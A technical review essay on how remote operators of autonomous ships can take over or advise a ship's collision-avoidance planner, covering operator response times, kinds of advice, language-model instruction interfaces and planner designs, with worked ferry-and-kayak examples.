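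On these averages, captains had about five minutes to spare even in the worst case, but some individual captains ran out of time. Nine of the 47 put their emergency response time at five minutes, and the longest times given reached ten. Eight of those nine had last served on container ships, which are fast. At 18 knots, a ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes.

The captains also rated how well they had learned what was going on. In the most stressful situations, 27 of 37 considered the officer's explanation effective, while only 18 considered the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment effective and 11 considered them ineffective. An officer can say that a fishing boat has been behaving strangely for ten minutes, which no standard alarm is likely to convey. An operator ashore who takes control of an unmanned ship has only the equipment to go by, at least at first.

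These are recollections, sometimes of events years ago, and Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that memory can be unreliable and that such a small sample is hardly representative. The times also include the walk to the bridge. An operator already at a desk should respond faster, but lacks some of a captain's advantages, such as a view from the windows and a colleague who has been watching the traffic.

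### The MUNIN trials

An older study came closer to the work of a remote operations centre but did not time it. Man, Lundh and colleagues (*From desk to field*, 2015) ran two days of trials for MUNIN, the European project on unmanned ships. Four master mariners and an engineer worked through five simulated scenarios, including two engine faults, heavy weather and a ship that ignored its duty to give way.

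Each operator monitored six ships on six dashboards. A dashboard had nine panels, each with a green, yellow or red flag, and a red flag meant the operator had to investigate and act at once. The operator asked a supervisor for help, and the supervisor could call in a captain or an engineer. When a ship needed precise handling, the operator and the captain were to move to a separate room with a joystick.

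Several things went wrong before anyone touched the controls. One operator, busy with several tasks, missed an alarm. At other times the alarm came late because its threshold was badly set, and one participant complained that it "didn't give us a proper time to react". Participants also found it hard to verify what the screens showed them. They missed feeling the ship move and hearing its engines, and asked for cameras and microphones on board. One admitted feeling no urgency even as events moved quickly.

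Man and colleagues trace some of the difficulty to the organisation of the centre, which could undermine the team's shared understanding of a situation. The arrangement also slows a takeover if the operator has to brief a supervisor, wait for a captain, explain the problem again and walk to another room. The NTNU experiment included none of these steps, because the person who noticed the danger also had the joystick.

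The trials cannot show how often such failures would happen, because they had five participants, about two hours of preparation and a prototype that sometimes malfunctioned. Alarms and displays may also have improved since 2015. Still, a more recent review of 100 studies relevant to how autonomous ships explain themselves to people (Zhang and Xu, 2025) finds a similar pattern, with unsafe human actions concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

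### The response-time test

These times matter because, under Rødseth and Wennersberg's condition, a ship can be left unattended only if the automation's minimum deadline (T<sub>DL</sub>) exceeds the operator's maximum response time (T<sub>MR</sub>).

Rødseth gave an earlier and stricter-looking version in his paper in Lee and Rødseth. It concerns the situations that the ship could enter next and that only an operator can handle. Call one of them ŝ. Let L(ŝ) be the time for which the ship can safely remain in it if nobody does anything, and let T<sub>OCL</sub> be the longest time the operator may take to respond. The condition is then

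L(ŝ) > T<sub>OCL</sub> for every ŝ that the ship could enter from its present state.

If the operator has still not acted when T<sub>OCL</sub> runs out, the ship carries out a fallback of its own.

This test is demanding because it covers every situation that could arise, including unlikely ones. A second boat may set off at any moment while the NTNU ferry crosses the canal, so that situation must be included. In the shorter condition, its L(ŝ) is at most 20 seconds. A centre whose operators may need 30 seconds to take over would therefore fail the test, even if the second boat had not set off. It would have to keep somebody at the controls during the crossing or improve the ferry.

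A ship can also pass the test wrongly if its designers left a situation off the list, such as the kayak that turns back. Rødseth and Wennersberg partly allow for this by requiring the operator's continuous attention, with a permitted response time of zero, when the automation does not know how long it can manage. But a ship with an uncertain planner would then need one person to watch it constantly even when nothing happens, which is the kind of work they want to eliminate.

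The condition also needs a figure for T<sub>MR</sub>. Rødseth and Wennersberg think it "very likely" that an operator in a remote operations centre could safely take over in less than a minute. This is their opinion, based partly on a car study in which seven seconds seemed to be enough. For a crew asleep on board, they give 20 minutes as an example.

A minute seems plausible as a typical takeover time for an alert operator with one small ferry, but much less so as a maximum, which has to cover the slowest operator in bad conditions. In the NTNU model, about three in ten takeovers were inadequate even when people had a full minute. Rødseth also acknowledged in the earlier paper that his team had not studied whether this kind of design would reduce the human problems it was meant to solve.

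### Two ships, and a ferry with a kayak

Two invented cases show how much depends on the response time. Let R be the distance between two vessels when the alert sounds, R<sub>a</sub> the distance at which avoiding action must begin, and v the speed at which they are closing. The operator's time budget is then

T = (R − R<sub>a</sub>) / v.

In the first case, two ships 2 nautical miles apart are closing at 20 knots and would meet in 6 minutes. If the turn has to start when they are 1 nautical mile apart, the operator has 3 minutes.

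| Response time | Where the figure comes from | Distance left when the operator acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Upper end of Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate | 1.67 nautical miles |
| 2.9 minutes | Average captain in an emergency | 1.03 nautical miles |
| 5 minutes | Nine of the 47 captains | 0.33 nautical miles |
| 10 minutes | The slowest captain in an emergency | None; the ships met 4 minutes earlier |

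An operator who responds within a minute has two minutes left to check the traffic and choose a manoeuvre, while one who takes as long as the average captain has six seconds. The captains' times include the walk to the bridge, so an operator at a desk should usually respond within a minute, unless they are already dealing with another ship or the decision has to go through a supervisor.

Rearranging the formula gives the distance at which the alert must sound, R<sub>a</sub> + vT<sub>MR</sub>. This is about 2.7 nautical miles for a five-minute response and about 4.3 for a ten-minute one. On open water, the designers may well be able to provide the extra distance. But the planner then has to predict further ahead, when the other ship has more time to change course, so the operator will get more alerts about encounters that would have resolved themselves.

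In the second case, a ferry and a kayak are 150 metres apart and closing at 6 knots, or about 3.1 metres per second, so they would meet in 49 seconds. But if the ferry needs to start slowing at 40 metres, as milliAmpere2 does, the operator has only about 36 seconds.

Both figures fall between the 20 and 60 seconds of the NTNU experiment, so its results don't show how many operators would be in time. Both figures would fail the response-time test if the maximum is a minute. An alert at about 225 metres would pass, but only if the ferry recognised the danger that early.

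If the planner wrongly predicts that the kayak will turn away, there is no alert, and the 36 seconds start when the danger arises, whether or not the operator is looking. An operator who spends the first 20 seconds on another ferry has 16 left. Nobody in the experiment took over in time under this combination of several ferries, no takeover request and very little time.

In the second case, even if advising is faster than steering, the operator must still notice the kayak and get advice to the planner within the same 36 seconds. For encounters this short, either the operator has to be watching already or the ferry has to respond safely on its own. In the first case there is enough time for either advice or a takeover, so the choice can depend on which is likely to produce the better manoeuvre.

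### When the connection fails

Every response time so far assumes that the operator's commands reach the ship. In November 2025, MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, assessed the risks of remote navigation on inland waterways for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public works agency. It identified 11 main areas of risk and concluded that remote navigation is not yet feasible without significant safeguards. A critical concern is that the vessel could completely lose its data connection to the remote operations centre.

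When the connection drops, the operator's maximum response time in the response-time test becomes as long as the outage, and no alert can come early enough to make up for that. MARIN considers that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track. Advice also needs the connection, but a ship that was only taking advice is already steering itself when the connection is lost. A ship under direct control has to start steering itself at that moment, possibly halfway through a manoeuvre that its planner did not choose.

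## What kinds of advice can an operator give?

Advice can enter the ship's software at any stage between the sensors and steering control. For driverless cars, *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) divides the software into sensing, planning and acting, and sorts six forms of remote help by the parts that the person replaces or assists.

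Three of the six are forms of remote driving. In direct control, the person works a steering wheel and pedals over a mobile network. Shared control is the same, except that the car overrides any command that would cause a collision. In trajectory guidance, the person draws a path and sets the speed along it, and the car follows it without replanning. The other three are forms of remote assistance. In waypoint guidance, the person clicks points on a map or camera image, and the car plans its own path through them. In interactive path planning, the car proposes several paths and the person picks one. In perception modification, the person corrects the car's model of its surroundings.

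*Sailing with a Ghost Ship* (Jung, 2017), a design thesis on cargo ships, cites a coarser scale that Porathe and colleagues proposed in 2014. It has three levels: the operator updates the voyage plan, tells the ship to make a specific manoeuvre, or sets the rudder and thruster. Porathe and colleagues call the middle level "direct control", although the ship still does the steering.

The ship scale has no level for correcting what the ship perceives or predicts. The road survey covers perception, but none of its six forms corrects a prediction about another road user, which is the kind of correction needed in the kayak example. Excluding remote driving, the survey lists three kinds of advice. Adding predictions, limits, priorities, and the approval or veto of a single manoeuvre brings the total to seven. The table entries are judgments about how each kind works, not measurements.

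| Advice | What the operator must know | When it must arrive | Data link | What the ship still decides | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct what the ship perceives | What one object is | Before the ship reaches the object | Clear pictures to shore, a short message back | Prediction, route and manoeuvre | The operator dismisses a real hazard |
| Correct what the ship predicts | What one vessel may do next | While a small manoeuvre is still enough | Recent pictures and tracks, a short message back | How to allow for each possibility | The software has no input for it |
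| Add a limit | Which water, speed or period is unsafe | Before the ship would break the limit | Chart and traffic, a short message back | Everything within the limit | The limit rules out the only safe way past |
| Change priorities | Which goal matters most, and how the planner weighs it | Usually well before an encounter | Low demand | Everything, using the new weights | The effect is too small or unexpected |
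| Set a waypoint or path | Depth, traffic and room along the way | Before the ship has to turn | Up-to-date chart and traffic, a short message back | Steering and avoidance along the way | The path goes out of date |
| Choose among proposed manoeuvres | Which option suits the situation | Before the options expire | The options and a picture to judge them by | Which options to offer, and how to carry one out | Every option contains the same mistake |
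| Approve or veto one manoeuvre | Whether the proposal is safe | Before a fixed deadline | The reply must get through in time | The manoeuvre itself | Silence has the wrong effect |

The operator's message is small in every row. The ship has to send far more data to the operator, who needs pictures and tracks to judge by. Delay matters less than in direct control. Majstorović and colleagues point out that the safety of direct control depends heavily on how fast and stable the network is.

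In the kayak case, there is little time to give any of the seven kinds of advice. If the paddler turns back now, the ship and the kayak will be closer than the required 200 metres after about 82 seconds and will meet after 120. The advice has to reach the planner well before the gap falls to 200 metres, since the ship needs time to turn or slow down.

### Correcting what the ship perceives

An operator can tell the ship what an object is. For example, a diver's flag on a buoy means that there may be people under the water, but a planner that works only with positions and speeds treats it as a small fixed object. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) used 40 harbour scenes to test language models that can interpret images, and found that the models frequently confused diver's flags with buoys or background clutter. The flag in the test flew from a blue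 buoy, which is unusual, so other flags may be easier to recognise. Once the operator has labelled the flag correctly, the ship works out how far away to pass.

The most detailed design for this kind of advice was developed for cars. *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle* (Feiler and Diermeyer, 2021) starts from a trade-off in object detection. The software reports an object only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. A high threshold makes it miss real objects, which can cause a crash, and a low one makes it report objects that don't exist. Designers therefore have to accept some false detections, so a car occasionally stops for an object that isn't there.

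In their system, the remote operator sees the camera pictures with the detected objects drawn over them and marks an area that is safe to drive through. The software starts in "planning mode", where it shows which objects it would ignore and which path the car would take. The car moves only after the operator switches to "driving mode". The operator is responsible only for the marked area and must withdraw the mark if something enters the area, so Feiler and Diermeyer recommend capping the car's speed. Because the operator may have to withdraw the mark, the link must also keep working after the operator has sent the advice.

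Feiler and Diermeyer tested the system in a simulator with five kinds of situation, including a false object one metre in front of a real one. Operators got the car moving again when it had stopped unnecessarily and recognised when it had stopped for good reason. They expect this to be less work than driving remotely, but they did not measure workload. Their method needs software with a separate perception stage. If a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering commands, there is generally nowhere to insert the operator's correction. Kerbl and Diermeyer (2026) have since extended the method in *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely*.

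Some corrections make the ship less cautious, such as telling it that an object it has detected is not real, and a mistake can cause a collision. If the operator instead labels a diver's flag, the ship becomes more cautious, and a mistake usually leads only to a detour, although an unnecessary turn can bring the ship closer to other traffic. A ship could sensibly accept most cautious corrections at once and ask for confirmation of the others.

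In the kayak case the software has made no such mistake. Even if it had labelled the kayak as a buoy, correcting the label would help only if the planner treats kayaks differently from other objects.

### Correcting what the ship predicts

The road survey does not describe an input that would let the operator say that the kayak may turn back. The nearest substitute is to mark the water between the kayak and the ship's track as an obstacle, since the road method can mark an area as blocked as well as free. This would make the ship keep away, but it would also put a false object in the situation picture, which would not move with the kayak and which somebody would have to remember to delete.

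A better input would attach to the kayak itself and give the planner a second possible movement to allow for. The planner would then look for a manoeuvre that keeps 200 metres away both if the kayak continues and if it turns back now. With the numbers in the example, a turn of 20 degrees to port is enough. The ship would pass about 207 metres from the kayak if it turned back and 487 metres from it if it didn't. (These figures, like those that follow, assume that the ship can change course or speed instantly, so a real ship would need more room.)

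If the kayak turns back at once but the ship does nothing for a minute, the turn the ship needs to make grows to about 40 degrees. A planner that keeps recalculating would detect the kayak's turn by itself, but only after the kayak had made it. The operator's advice lets the ship respond before then.

In the kayak case, an operator needs less knowledge to give this input than to give any of the other six, but can easily overuse it. If the operator marks every kayak in a busy channel as likely to turn, the planner may find no acceptable route and stop the ship.

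### Limits and priorities

A limit restricts the planner's options without giving it a reason. Common examples are an area to avoid, a maximum speed, a minimum distance, and a period in which the ship must not enter a stretch of water. The operator has to know what is unsafe, but not how to steer around it.

Some limits work much better than others in the kayak case. Suppose the operator raises the minimum distance from 200 to 400 metres. The predicted approach of 345 metres is now too close, so the planner manoeuvres. But it still predicts that the kayak will move away, so it turns the ship only 7 degrees to port, which would be enough to keep them 400 metres apart. If the kayak turns back instead, it could come within about 71 metres of the ship unless the planner detects the turn and recalculates in time.

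A speed cap works better here. At 2 metres per second (about 4 knots), the ship would pass 216 metres from the kayak if the kayak turned back and 504 metres away if it continued. This works even if the planner has no information about kayaks. But a large ship could not slow down that quickly, and many ships steer poorly at low speed. A time window, such as an order to stay out of the channel for five minutes, would have to come even earlier.

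Limits can also conflict. In the example, the rest of the paddler's group is waiting on the other side of the channel, to port. If the operator draws a no-go area around the group, the 20-degree turn may no longer be possible, and slowing down may be the only way to satisfy both limits. An operator who adds limits one at a time may not notice that together the limits leave the ship no route.

An operator can also change the ship's priorities, which are looser than limits. Christensen and colleagues explain that many collision-avoidance planners simulate a set of possible courses and speeds and give each a score that combines collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and the effort of the manoeuvre. Changing the priorities changes how much each part counts towards the score. For example, the operator might tell the ship that distance from small craft matters more than arriving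 on time.

This may not change the encounter with the kayak, because 345 metres already looks comfortable, but it may make the ship avoid every other small craft that afternoon. The operator can't predict these effects without a good understanding of the scoring. Priorities suit lasting conditions, such as a regatta or a shortage of fuel, better than a single boat that may turn in the next minute.

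### Waypoints and paths

The operator can also do part of the planning by setting a waypoint. A waypoint about 220 metres to port of the track, level with the kayak's present position, produces the same 20-degree turn that the planner would have found by itself. But the operator then has to check the depth there, the position of the waiting group and any ship coming up from behind. The ship still steers itself and can deviate to avoid something it detects on the way.

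The design poster *Designing Remote Assistance Interfaces for Automated Vehicles* points out that setting a path gives the operator more freedom than choosing from a menu. It also works well despite network delays. On the road, however, the operator has little chance to adjust the path while the car is moving, so the car may drive and stop repeatedly. Stopping to wait for the next waypoint is awkward at sea because the ship keeps drifting.

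Feiler and Diermeyer doubt that drawing a path solves the right problem. A car's planner usually searches all the known free space. If it finds no path where one exists, the error is probably in the car's perception, and the car will detect the same false obstacle on the path the operator draws. This argument is convincing for a car that has stopped, but it applies less directly to the ship, whose planner has found a path, but an unsafe one. The ship has a related problem, because nothing makes its planner keep away from the kayak after the waypoint, so the ship may turn back towards it.

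Waypoints are most useful when the operator has time and knows something about the whole route. *A Mission Exchange Model (MEZ) for Autonomous Inland Waterway Navigation* (2025) covers this slower planning, in which the operator prepares the voyage from shore and coordinates with the centres that run bridges and locks.

### Choosing among the ship's proposals

When the ship proposes manoeuvres, the operator only has to compare them. In the road systems that Majstorović and colleagues review, the software generates many possible paths, groups similar ones and shows the operator the best of each group. The operator picks one, and the software smooths it and checks it for obstacles before the car follows it.

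*Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (2023) adds an explanation of which of the car's normal operating limits each path would relax, so the operator knows what they are being asked to permit. A ship might similarly offer to wait or to leave the marked channel to pass the kayak, and state that the second option would relax its usual depth limit.

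Thomas Porathe of NTNU sketched a version for ships in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021). A solid green line shows the manoeuvre the ship has chosen when it meets another vessel. Dashed green lines show alternatives that also comply with the collision regulations, while yellow and red lines show those that don't. The operator can override the ship's choice by clicking another line. The paper presents only a design, because pandemic restrictions at the time prevented user tests.

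Road specialists tend to like this form of help. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, asked eight experts to try six concepts. According to *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which summarises the study, they recommended combining shared control, collaborative planning and perception modification. The recommendation did not include drawing waypoints.

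Any system that waits for the ship to propose something would give the operator no choices in the kayak example, because the ship predicts no conflict. Porathe acknowledges that if the software has not detected that something is wrong, there will be no warning and his display will not open. If the operator could ask for options anyway, the planner would probably rank holding course first, because all its options would be based on the same prediction. The operator could still pick a wide turn to port, but would have to ignore the ranking.

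### Approval and veto

The smallest input an operator can give is a yes or no to a single manoeuvre. Under approval before action, the ship does not act until the operator says yes. Under a veto, the ship announces what it will do and goes ahead unless the operator objects in time.

The ship can't tell why an operator is silent. The operator may agree, may not have looked yet, or may have sent a reply that a broken connection never delivered. The designers therefore have to decide in advance which mistake they would rather make. Let p be the probability that the proposed manoeuvre is wrong, A the harm of carrying out a wrong manoeuvre, and N the harm of not carrying out a right one. If nobody answers, the expected harm is

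(1 − p)N under approval, and pA under a veto.

The veto is safer when pA < (1 − p)N, where p is the probability that the ship's proposal is wrong, A is the harm from a wrong manoeuvre and N is the harm from missing a right one. Suppose the ship's proposals are right nine times out of ten. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the comparison is 0.1 against 0.9, which favours the veto. If a wrong manoeuvre is 20 times as harmful as a missed one, the comparison becomes 2 against 0.9, and the ship should wait for approval.

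This helps explain why approval suits a stopped car better than a moving ship. A car that waits for permission to drive around an obstacle loses time but is usually safe, while a ship that waits for permission to turn keeps moving towards the hazard. In the European Union, a remote assistant can confirm manoeuvres that a highly automated vehicle suggests, while the vehicle remains responsible for driving, according to Schrank (2026).

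Porathe favours the veto for this reason. In his design, the ship always has a plan and may already be carrying it out when it alerts the operator. A timer shows how long the operator has left to decide. He limits the operator to decisions with a horizon of one to ten minutes and leaves anything faster to the ship. He wants to avoid a repeat of the 2009 Air France crash in the Atlantic, in which the automation lost its speed readings and suddenly handed the aircraft to pilots who did not understand the situation.

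A ship can require an operator's approval for some decisions and allow a veto on others. The 2024 draft of the IMO's code for autonomous ships, as quoted by Christensen and colleagues, required approval before the navigation system could change the voyage plan. It also required that people could override the automation at all times, which works like a permanent veto. Approval is practical for a change of port because the ship can wait for an answer, which it often can't do when it has to turn to avoid a collision.

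Suppose the operator has marked the kayak as likely to turn and then switched to another ship. The planner proposes the 20-degree turn to port. If the turn needs the operator's approval, the ship holds its course while it waits and may hit the kayak. If the operator only has a veto, the ship turns in time. But an operator who is watching may veto the turn because it brings the ship too close to the waiting group. The ship then stays on its original course, which is no safer, so the operator also needs a way to request an alternative, such as slowing down.

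### Advice in words

Most of the inputs described so far need a button, menu or drawing tool that somebody designed in advance. An operator who can tell the ship in words what is wrong depends less on the designers having foreseen the problem. *Team Players*, from the trade magazine publisher Maritime Magazines, quotes a US general, Frank Donovan, who wants people to command unmanned craft in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". One such sentence can combine several kinds of advice.

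Language can also save time. Participants in the study *Word2Wave* (2024) programmed missions for an underwater vehicle in words, which took less than a tenth of the time that traditional interfaces did. But they planned the missions in advance, which is a different task from warning a moving ship about a kayak.

Christensen also led work on *AI Captain* (2025), a conversational system for surface vessels. Christensen and colleagues describe an operator who plans missions by talking with a language model and is explicitly the master, the person in charge of the ship. They also cite a simulator study in which people trusted a conversational radio interface less than a human officer.

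Several of these systems use a language model to turn the instruction into a plan and other software to control the vessel's movement. In *Maritime Mission Planning for Unmanned Surface Vessel using Large Language Model* (2025), GPT-4 writes the plan and a separate module plans the path and steers. In *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms*, Buchholz and Carlucho (2026) explain that language models cannot judge how long a command should run or whether it will make the vehicle drift into an obstacle, so their system leaves those questions to a second model that simulates the vehicle's motion.

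*RiverVLN* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a river-navigation system that turns instructions such as "Pass through the left bridge opening" into movement. The system uses a language model once, at the start, to split the instruction into search, approach and pass phases. Fixed rules then determine when each phase is complete. The software counts the bridge as passed only with evidence that the boat has travelled far enough, because the bridge can also disappear from view when the camera turns or the detector fails. The software plans about 6 metres ahead, then makes a new observation and replans after the boat has travelled about 3 metres. A conventional planner uses a map to avoid obstacles.

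The boat completed its task in 79% of simulated runs on average. Wu and colleagues also tested the method on a real boat. They warn that a mistake about the current phase is hard to undo on water, since the boat can't stop or turn immediately.

The language model can choose from only seven phases: search, approach, manoeuvre, pass, and three ways of stopping. None of them can express a warning that a kayak may turn back. The operator can type any sentence, but it has an effect only if the designers anticipated that kind of advice and gave the software a category for it. A system meant to take advice would need categories for predictions and limits as well as destinations.

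### Ambiguity and the read-back

Ordinary sentences leave out details that a planner needs. If the operator types "watch out for the kayak" when there are several in the channel, the message doesn't specify which one. It also doesn't specify whether the ship should slow down, turn or merely track the kayak more closely, or when the warning expires. "Pass to the left of the kayak" is worse, because it could mean the ship's left or the kayak's, and the wrong reading could send the ship towards the kayak. Even the collision regulations require ships to pass at a "safe distance" without giving a number. An experienced officer can interpret that, but a planner can't use it until somebody supplies a figure.

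The usual remedy is to show the operator the interpreted plan before the vessel acts on it. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026) does this for underwater vehicles. One language model checks whether the vehicle can carry out the mission, and another drafts the plan with the operator, who can approve or edit the commands. Feiler and Diermeyer's planning mode does the same for a marked area on the road.

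For the kayak, the ship should show its new track, identify the kayak and state whether the plan allows for the kayak turning back. A larger minimum distance leads to a 7-degree turn to port and a corrected prediction to a 20-degree turn to port, which may look much alike on a small chart. The added information lets the operator tell them apart, though an operator in a hurry may still approve a plan based on a misreading of the instruction.

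Checking also uses up some of the 80 seconds. The ship acts on a typed warning only after the operator approves the read-back, so an operator who looks away after typing may cancel the warning by accident. The ship could slow down while it waits, if that is safe in the surrounding traffic. For an encounter this short, though, a button marked "may turn" is probably quicker and less ambiguous than a sentence. Words are more useful for planning a voyage, or for a problem that has no button and leaves the operator a few minutes to check that the ship has understood.

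## How does the planner use the advice, and what if it is wrong?

The planner has to turn the operator's advice, whether a button press or a typed sentence, into something it can calculate with, such as a second possible path for the kayak or a new way of scoring manoeuvres. How much the advice then affects the plan depends on the planner's method. Some planners search for one good manoeuvre and keep no record of the others, so the operator has little to choose from or correct.

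### Five outputs and six actions

*A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes five forms of planner output and six actions a person can take in response. Switching to manual steering is always possible, while the other five actions depend on what the planner shows.

| What the planner shows | What the operator can do, besides switching to manual |
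|---|---|
| One safe manoeuvre | Accept it |
| The best manoeuvre by the planner's own scoring | Accept it, or change the scoring |
| A list of safe manoeuvres | Pick one from the list |
| The whole region of safe manoeuvres | Pick any point in the region |
| Every region of dangerous manoeuvres | Pick any point outside them, or enter a manoeuvre and have the planner check it |

Huang and colleagues compared 14 algorithms and found that only one, the velocity-obstacle method, fully provides all five outputs. It first works out every dangerous combination of speed and course. The remaining combinations are safe, so the planner can list some of them, search them for the best one, or check one that the operator enters. Methods that test a grid of manoeuvres come close, but they don't test the manoeuvres between grid points.

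All six actions concern the manoeuvre or how the planner scores it. None corrects what the ship perceives or predicts, so the operator cannot tell this system that the kayak may turn.

### A map of dangerous speeds and courses

A velocity obstacle is the set of all velocities that would bring the ship too close to another vessel if that vessel kept its own course and speed. Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach*, relate it to the closest point of approach. If R is the required minimum distance and the vessels are still further apart than R, a velocity belongs to the set exactly when

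t\* > 0 and d\* ≤ R.

The condition on time matters because two vessels that have already passed each other can have a small d\* at a time in the past. The velocity-obstacle method uses the same arithmetic as the simple planner at the start, but applies it to every speed and course the ship could choose, not just its current speed and course.

In the kayak example, the ship travels at 5 metres per second and has to stay 200 metres away from the kayak. If the planner predicts that the kayak will keep going, the dangerous courses run from about 16 to 49 degrees to starboard, well clear of the present course. If the kayak turns back now, they run from about 19 degrees to port to 21 degrees to starboard, with the present course in the middle. An operator who marks the kayak as likely to turn would add the second range to the first. Together the ranges block all courses from about 19 degrees to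 port to 49 degrees to starboard, and the nearest safe course is the 20-degree turn to port.

These figures assume that the ship can turn instantly. Huang and colleagues use a generalised version that allows for the ship's slow response. Let Δ be a change in the desired speed and course, **p**(t) the position the ship would reach at time t without that change, G(t) the effect of the change on its position by then, and **q**(t) the other ship's predicted position. The changes that lead to a collision at time t are

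D(t) = {Δ : |**p**(t) + G(t)Δ − **q**(t)| ≤ R},

and the full collision set D combines D(t) for all future times.

The automatic mode then follows three rules in order. If the ship's reference velocity (the one it would follow if nothing were in the way) is outside the collision set, the ship takes it. If not, but the velocity it last chose is still safe, the ship keeps that. Otherwise the planner looks for the safe change with the lowest cost,

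J = 81 × (change in speed)² + 1 × (change in course)².

The weights reflect navigators' habit of turning rather than slowing down. In the planner's units, it penalizes a speed change of one unit as much as a course change of nine units. An operator who wants the ship to slow down more readily would have to lower the weight on speed changes, which is 81.

The first rule would cause trouble with the kayak. An operator could pick the 20-degree turn to port without waiting for an alert, which is an advantage over systems that only offer proposals. But the pick would not change the planner's prediction that the kayak will move away, so the planner would still count the original course as safe. As the rules are written, the ship would return to that course once the operator stopped entering new choices.

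### The two-ship simulation

Huang and colleagues tried the system on a simulated ship almost 88 metres long, with a safety distance of 0.2 nautical miles. The ship sailed north at 10 knots and met another heading south-west at the same speed. Under the collision regulations the first ship had to give way, so the other held its course and speed. They simulated three versions of the first ship, with different assumptions about how it moves and which quantities its controller tracks.

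In automatic mode, all three versions avoided the collision by turning to port. Huang and colleagues consider this a breach of the collision regulations, which they deliberately left out of the automatic mode. They leave it to the operator to apply the rules because the rules do not list every permitted action and navigators interpret them differently.

The ship seems to have turned to port, although the paper's wording is confusing. It describes the suggestion as a turn to port but then has the ship "increasing its heading", which on a compass would be a turn to starboard. Elsewhere, it calls a change of course from 86 to 73 degrees a turn to starboard, so its angles seem to run anticlockwise.

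In the second run, the operator picked a safe point to starboard. The ship turned that way and did not swing back to port at the next step, because a turn to port was no longer the smallest change. If an operator picks a point inside the collision set, the system raises an alarm, but the paper does not describe it refusing the point.

Picking a speed and course is close to direct control, but it still counts as advice because the planner checks the choice and resumes deciding when the operator stops. But Huang and colleagues say the operator has to monitor the system the whole time, so this method would not free anyone to look after six ships.

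The paper reports no human participants, so the simulation shows that the software can accept and carry out a starboard turn, but not that a navigator would notice the breach in time or read the map correctly. Leaving the rules to people does not guarantee compliance either. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions that found breaches of the regulations were the largest contributing factor.

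### Scoring a fixed set of manoeuvres

Scenario-based predictive control works with a short list of manoeuvres instead of a map. *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, 2016) describes a planner that considers 13 course changes, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15. It combines each with four engine settings, from normal speed to full reverse, which makes 52 manoeuvres. The planner simulates the ship's path under each manoeuvre, including the effects of wind and current, and carries out the one with the lowest hazard score. It repeats this about every five seconds. *Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance* reports North Sea trials of an autonomous vessel with a planner from the same broad family, model predictive control.

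The hazard score of a manoeuvre is

H = max(C × R + K) + f + g,

where max picks out the worst moment with the worst obstacle. The risk factor R is zero if the other vessel stays outside a safety distance d<sub>s</sub>. Inside that distance, with typical settings, it is

R = (1/τ) × (d<sub>s</sub>/d)⁴,

where d is the predicted distance and τ is the time until that moment. Halving the distance multiplies the risk by 16, while a danger twice as far in the future counts half as much. C increases with the square of the relative speed. K is a penalty for breaking the rules on head-on and crossing encounters, and g is a penalty for the danger of running aground. The remaining term, f, penalises leaving the planned course or speed, with a higher penalty for turns to port. It also penalises switching to a different manoeuvre, so that the ship stays predictable.

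The method can allow for uncertainty by scoring each manoeuvre against several possible futures. Johansen and colleagues suggest varying each obstacle's speed by 1 metre per second and its direction by 3 degrees. These variations would not include the kayak turning back, because even at the lowest speed it would still be moving away and would pass at about 240 metres. The researchers also suggest a future in which another vessel turns to starboard, but this is meant for crews who are following the collision regulations and would not cover a paddler who turns round to rejoin friends.

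An operator's cue could add the missing future. The software already has a place for it, but neither this paper nor a shorter one by Johansen, Cristofaro and Perez, *Ship Collision Avoidance Using Scenario-Based Model Predictive Control*, describes such an input. The shorter paper's design does include an operator control centre for monitoring, diagnosing faults and intervening.

### How one cue changes the choice

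To illustrate the effect with a simplified score and invented numbers, suppose the planner scores each manoeuvre as 100 times the probability of a collision, plus a penalty for deviating from the plan, so a lower score is better. The waiting group of kayaks rules out a turn to port, which leaves three options. The turn to starboard has to be wide, about 50 degrees, to clear the kayak whichever way it goes.

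| Manoeuvre | Cost before the cue | Cost after the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 2 + 0 = 2 | 20 + 0 = 20 |
| Slow down | 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Turn to starboard | 0.1 + 5 = 5.1 | 0.2 + 5 = 5.2 |

The planner holds its course until it receives the cue, then turns to starboard. The operator did not choose or mention the turn. The cue raises the estimated probability of a collision on the present course from 2% to 20%, and the turn becomes the best option because its own risk hardly depends on what the kayak does.

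The designers still have to decide how far the planner should trust the cue. Suppose the planner gives the cue a weight w, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (trust it fully), and the cost of each action changes linearly with w. Holding course then costs 2 + 18w, slowing down 4.5 + 2.5w, and turning 5.1 + 0.1w. Below a weight of about 0.16, the ship holds its course, as it would without the cue. Between 0.16 and 0.25 it slows down, and above 0.25 it turns. A planner that gives its operators' cues too little weight may therefore never act on them, even if it accepts every one.

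The shorter paper by Johansen and colleagues doesn't need the weight because it judges each manoeuvre by its worst possible outcome. Every possibility then counts in full, however unlikely. This works when there is one doubtful kayak nearby, but if the operator marks twenty, the ship will probably stop.

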